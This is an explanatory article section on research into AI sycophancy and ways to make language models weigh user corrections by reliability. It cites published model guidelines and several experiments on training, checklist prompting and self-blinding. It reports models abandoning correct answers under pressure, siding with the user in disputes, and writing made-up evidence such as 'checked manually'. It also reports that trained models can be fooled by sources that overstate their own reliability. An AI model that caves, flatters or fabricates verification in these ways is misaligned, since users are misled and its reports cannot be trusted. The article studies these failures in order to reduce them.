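Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, describes the model's sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. This is compatible with the 78 per cent that Shapira and colleagues found, because Anthropic was comparing Sonnet 5 with its predecessor and the two tests may cover different behaviour. But a developer would also need to know how often each model accepts correct corrections to tell whether Sonnet 5 is more selective than Sonnet 4.6 or only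 more stubborn.

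## Training and prompting models to weigh reliability

A developer can train a model to compare a source's reliability with its own confidence, so that it accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and change what it writes down or sees when a user disagrees. Researchers have tried both. AI companies publish rules that describe the behaviour they want, but only in general terms.

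### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, already told them not to change their position merely to agree with the user. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the current version, dated 29 October 2026, has five underlying values. The most relevant here is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

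The new Spec also warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which OpenAI thinks undermines that person's agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The passage concerns choices, such as whether to send an angry email. A model can warn the user and still leave the decision to them, but respecting a user's choices does not require the model to agree when they get a date wrong.

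Anthropic asks its Claude models for calibrated uncertainty in the constitution it published in January 2026. It also advises Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure that two medicines are safe together, and a user who claims to be a pharmacist disagrees without giving a reason. Honesty requires the model to report its real confidence, but these principles leave it to judge how far that confidence should fall. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news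 report that cites Reuters.

### Why ordinary training misses reliability

Yang and Yeung tested whether training can teach a model to switch only when the source's reliability exceeds its own confidence. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B.

Each of their questions has two possible answers and comes with clues of known reliability. If a clue that is right 70 per cent of the time and another that is right 60 per cent of the time both point to answer A, the odds of A are 7/3 × 6/4 = 3.5, or 78 per cent confidence. A second message then gives the opposite answer. The model should keep its answer if the message contains only social pressure or comes from a source that is right half the time. It should switch if the source is reliable enough to outweigh the clues.

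In the usual training against sycophancy, the preferred reply depends on the form of the message. The model learns to keep its answer after a bare assertion and to change it after testimony that includes a rationale. Even if half the sources giving testimony were only guessing, the prompts and preferred replies would not change, so the model would learn the same behaviour.

Yang and Yeung varied how much the training rewarded a model for changing its answer after testimony. The table shows how often the model responded correctly in each case.

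| Weight on accepting testimony | Resisted bare pressure | Accepted a reliable source | Rejected a useless source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 25% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |

If a model responds to both sources in the same way, its last two figures add up to 100. The untrained model's add up to 119, so it could distinguish the sources a little. The trained models' figures add up to between 84 and 107, so the training mostly destroyed that ability. (Sums below 100 may partly reflect malformed replies, which counted as errors.)

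Yang and Yeung present this as an experimental result, not a theorem, and it may not hold when the evidence itself differs from the pressure. For example, resistance training made Llama 3.1 8B more selective on the PopQA questions used by Ma and colleagues, because the model could read the supporting passage. In Yang and Yeung's test, the model can tell good sources from useless ones only by their stated reliability.

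### Putting reliability into the training data

Their remedy is to have each source state the probability that it is right, and to reward the model for switching only when that probability is higher than the confidence the clues justify. The same probability can justify switching on one question but not on another, so the model cannot always decide correctly from it alone. Training took only 180 steps and adjusted a small set of added weights.

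| Method, on Qwen2.5-7B | Share of decisions that were right |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.64 |
| The rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.46 |
| Supervised imitation of the right replies | 0.50 |
| Direct preference optimisation, average of three runs | 0.84 |
| A different preference method, average of three runs | 0.86 |

Training a model to imitate good replies may fail because the model never sees the bad ones, which here differ only in whether they accept the correction. Preference training shows the model both replies and trains it to favor the good one.

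The accuracy of 0.84 is fairly weak evidence that the model uses its own confidence. If the test used each combination of the training values equally often, a model could score 0.83 by ignoring its confidence and switching whenever the source's reliability was at least 0.90. In all three runs, the model required higher reliability before switching when it was more confident, which is better evidence.

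The threshold didn't rise enough, though. Yang and Yeung describe it as about 0.1 too high, but the error varied. Over the three runs, the threshold averaged 0.75 when it should have been 0.60, and 0.89 when it should have been 0.90. The model was therefore too resistant to correction when it was unsure and about right when it was confident. People in the rainfall task also varied their weights less than they should have.

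On the kinds of messages used in training, the model accepted every clearly reliable source and rejected every useless one. It resisted bare pressure about 74 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent. The method also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to an average of 0.87 across three runs, though one run reached only 0.74.

The model was less accurate on reliabilities it had not seen in training, such as 0.65 and 0.75. It scored 0.66 on these, compared with about 0.63 for always keeping the answer on an even spread of cases. Writing the reliability as a percentage hardly changed accuracy (0.81), but describing a source as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases" lowered it to 0.43. This is a serious gap because people often describe track records this way.

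This test also differs from most conversations because the right confidence follows from clues in the prompt. A model asked about Bruch instead has to judge how well it remembers a fact, and Yang and Yeung's results do not show that training on clues improves that judgement.

### Sources that describe themselves

The most important limit is that Yang and Yeung's trained model learned to trust the reliability figure in a source's own message, which made it easier for a dishonest source to fool. They gave the model an independent audit of a source, then had the source claim a different figure for itself. The model followed the audit in 25 per cent of cases after training, compared with 46 per cent before.

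Most users never say how reliable they are, and those who do may exaggerate. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate change by disagreeing, posing as experts and arguing with made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their answers, most of them at the first objection. Illingworth then tried similar pressure in an informal test of 27 conversations, about nine each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only ChatGPT gave way.

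A sensible model would treat a stated reliability as another claim to weigh. Suppose half the people who say they are right 95 per cent of the time really are, and the rest are guessing between two answers. Their average reliability is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

A model with a confidence of 0.80 should therefore keep its answer, although it would switch if it took the 95 per cent literally. To train this behaviour, a developer would need examples in which sources overstate their reliability and an audit or track record reveals the overstatement. Yang and Yeung suggest adding such conflicts.

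In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced persuasion-balanced training, an earlier method that does not depend on stated reliabilities. They generated branching dialogues between models answering trivia questions, then used preference training to teach models to accept persuasion that led to a better answer and resist persuasion that led to a worse one. Training models only to accept persuasion made them worse at resisting it, and vice versa, while training on both worked best when the test contained both. Balanced training also made the results of teams of a strong and a weak model depend less on which one spoke first. But rewarding the right outcome can teach a model to judge arguments and its own knowledge without teaching it how much to trust a particular kind of source.

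### Recording confidence before the user replies

A developer who cannot retrain a model can have it assess its own work before it sees the user's next message. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), the agent does this in a private checklist. The checklist contains the main claims behind its work, its confidence in each one and the supporting evidence, such as a passing test. It also lists approaches that the agent or user has already rejected.

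When the message arrives, the agent works out which claims it affects and leaves the others alone. The response depends on the agent's recorded confidence and how specific the objection is:

| Recorded confidence | Vague objection | Specific objection |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault, and revise only if it is real |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before editing | Fix the claim and keep the rest |

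Bui tested the method on five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one experiment, each model had a finished report or calculation and received a single challenge to it. Fifteen good drafts received mistaken criticism and five flawed drafts received a valid correction, for 100 trials across the five models.

| Method | Good drafts spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts repaired (of 25) | Drafts that passed afterwards (of 100) |
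|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 | 24 | 58 |
| Checklist written after the criticism | 34 | 24 | 65 |
| Checklist written before, without confidence figures | 32 | 23 | 66 |
| Checklist written before, with confidence figures | 9 | 23 | 89 |

The cave rate fell from 55 to 12 per cent. The correction rate fell from 96 to 92 per cent, a difference of one draft. The timing of the checklist clearly mattered, because writing it after reading the criticism helped much less. It is less certain how much the confidence figures mattered, because Bui also changed the revision rule when removing them. The correction rate is also imprecise, because there were only 20 scenarios. The checklist did not help the strongest model, 4.0 Argon, which spoiled no good drafts without it and one with it.

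A larger test used 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Half the hints challenged a right answer and half pointed out a real mistake. Bui averaged the share of bad hints that a model resisted and the share of good hints that it accepted. The checklist raised this average by 6 to 7 points in the four smaller models, for example from 71.6 to 79.0 per cent in 3.8 Flash. Models that were told to be stubborn resisted more bad hints, but they also rejected more good ones.

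In Bui's code-review tests, models reversed 12.2 per cent of their correct judgements after a complaint with no failing test when they didn't have the checklist, and 0.02 per cent when they did. A model that never changed its judgement after such a complaint would do equally well, so this result is little evidence that the checklist helps models tell valid complaints from mistaken ones. The tests with real bugs are more informative. When 3.8 Flash received a mixture of mistaken complaints and valid bug reports, it fixed 74 per cent of the real bugs with the checklist and 52 per cent without it.

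That test used a reduced version, in which the agent first rates its overall confidence and writes the checklist only if the rating is below 0.9. The full version needs an extra model call on every turn. The reduced version cut the tokens spent on checklists by 85 per cent and avoided committing the agent to code it had not finished or tested.

The method works badly when the recorded confidence is only a guess. On financial questions, the smaller models often made a wrong calculation and kept it even when the user offered a helpful hint. When asked for evidence on questions they could not check, models wrote filler such as "checked manually". A mistaken complaint can also appear in a later checklist as an established fact. Bui used simulated users and tested only Gemini models. After correction for multiple testing, 25 of the 85 main comparisons remained statistically significant.

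Thinking-in-Bets also never estimates how reliable the user is. It treats all vague objections as having little value, even though a user who rarely complains may have noticed something real. Asking the user which case failed is a good way to find out, if they can answer.

### Asking a copy that lacks the biasing detail

A developer can get a new judgement from a copy of the model that has not seen the user's opinion, instead of protecting the model's earlier judgement. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and gave the model both sides' accounts. They changed only which account was the user's and which came first.

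Both models favoured the user heavily. Making a party the user raised the log-odds of siding with that party by 9.34 on average for GPT-4.1 and by 16.10 for Qwen. In an evenly balanced dispute, the GPT-4.1 shift would raise the chance that the model sided with a given party from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

Telling the models to ignore who the user was did not solve the problem. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 whatever the instruction. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user by 5.94. In a separate test on decisions about people, such as loan applications, they told the models to answer as if the person's race or gender were unknown. The answers moved further from those the models gave when that information was absent.

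Hiding the information worked better. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", asked a fresh copy of the model for its verdict, and showed that verdict to the original model. The models usually followed it, which greatly reduced the bias. Some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83 per cent of cases when the verdict favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't, and Qwen did so in 94 and 89 per cent. Christian and Mazor call this "knowing sycophancy", but the gap shows only that the user's identity still influenced the models, not that they intended to favour the user.

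Each check requires at least one more model call and makes the user wait longer. On their own, the models seldom consulted a copy about a dispute, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. A developer would probably have to write the blinded prompt or train the model to write it.

These disputes have no right answer, so the experiment gives neither a cave rate nor a correction rate. Applying the method to corrections also requires choosing carefully what to hide from the copy. A copy given only the original question can show what the model would answer without the user's influence, but it will miss any good evidence in the correction. If the copy is given the evidence but not told who supplied it, it can assess the argument but not the speaker's reliability. A copy also makes the same mistakes as the original, so its agreement provides little independent evidence that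 an answer is correct.

### First estimates in people and models

Bui's idea comes from Annie Duke's book *Thinking in Bets*, which advises people to write down what they believe, and how sure they are, before they learn the outcome. Otherwise, hindsight changes how strong the earlier evidence seems. Judge-advisor experiments also record people's beliefs first, but only to measure the effect of the advice.

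In people, though, making a first estimate may worsen the usual tendency to discount advice, since Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's participants showed little bias when they had no estimate of their own. Committing to an answer first can help a model that overreacts to objections, but seeing its own answer can also make the model too confident, as happened with Gemma. The checklist limits this risk by recording doubts along with answers, so a claim with a confidence of 0.4 and no supporting check should be easy to give up.

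People cannot self-blind, because they cannot forget a complaint after reading it. They can instead ask a colleague who has not seen it, which is the closest substitute. A model can consult a copy of itself more quickly, but the copy is less independent than a colleague.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in four electricity bills, for 120, 110, 95 and 75 euros, and asks for the total. The model answers 305. The user replies: "No, it's 410. I'm an accountant, and you left out March." March is the bill for 95 euros. A model could handle the correction as follows, with invented probabilities:

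1. Record confidence. Before reading the reply, the model notes that it is 90 per cent sure of 305 and has not checked the sum. If it made no such note, a fresh copy could answer the question without seeing the user's reply.
2. Separate evidence from assertion. The figure of 410 and the user's profession are assertions. The missing March bill is a specific fault that the model can look for.
3. Estimate reliability. Suppose users point out a specific omission after 60 per cent of wrong totals and 2 per cent of right ones. The odds that 305 is right fall from 9 to 9 × 0.02/0.60 = 0.3, a confidence of 23 per cent. The user's profession should add little, because the model cannot verify it and accountants also make slips.
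4. Check if it is cheap. The model adds up the bills again, this time writing out each one: 120 + 110 + 95 + 75 = 400.
5. Revise. The answer becomes 400. The user was right about March and wrong about the total, so neither keeping 305 nor accepting 410 would have been correct.
6. Say why. The model replies that it left out the 95 euros for March, that the four bills come to 400, and that a total of 410 would require another 10 euros from somewhere.

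Bui's experiments support recording confidence first and checking specific objections. Estimating a user's reliability is still the weakest of these steps, because developers would need data on how often different kinds of user corrections turn out to be right.

The estimate matters most when the model cannot check the claim. Suppose the same user says the electricity tariff changed in 2019, while the model is 80 per cent sure it was 2018 and has no access to the records. If users who make such claims are right 60 per cent of the time and these are the only two plausible years, the model's confidence should fall to 73 per cent. It should still answer 2018, but tell the user it is less sure than before and that an old bill would settle the question.
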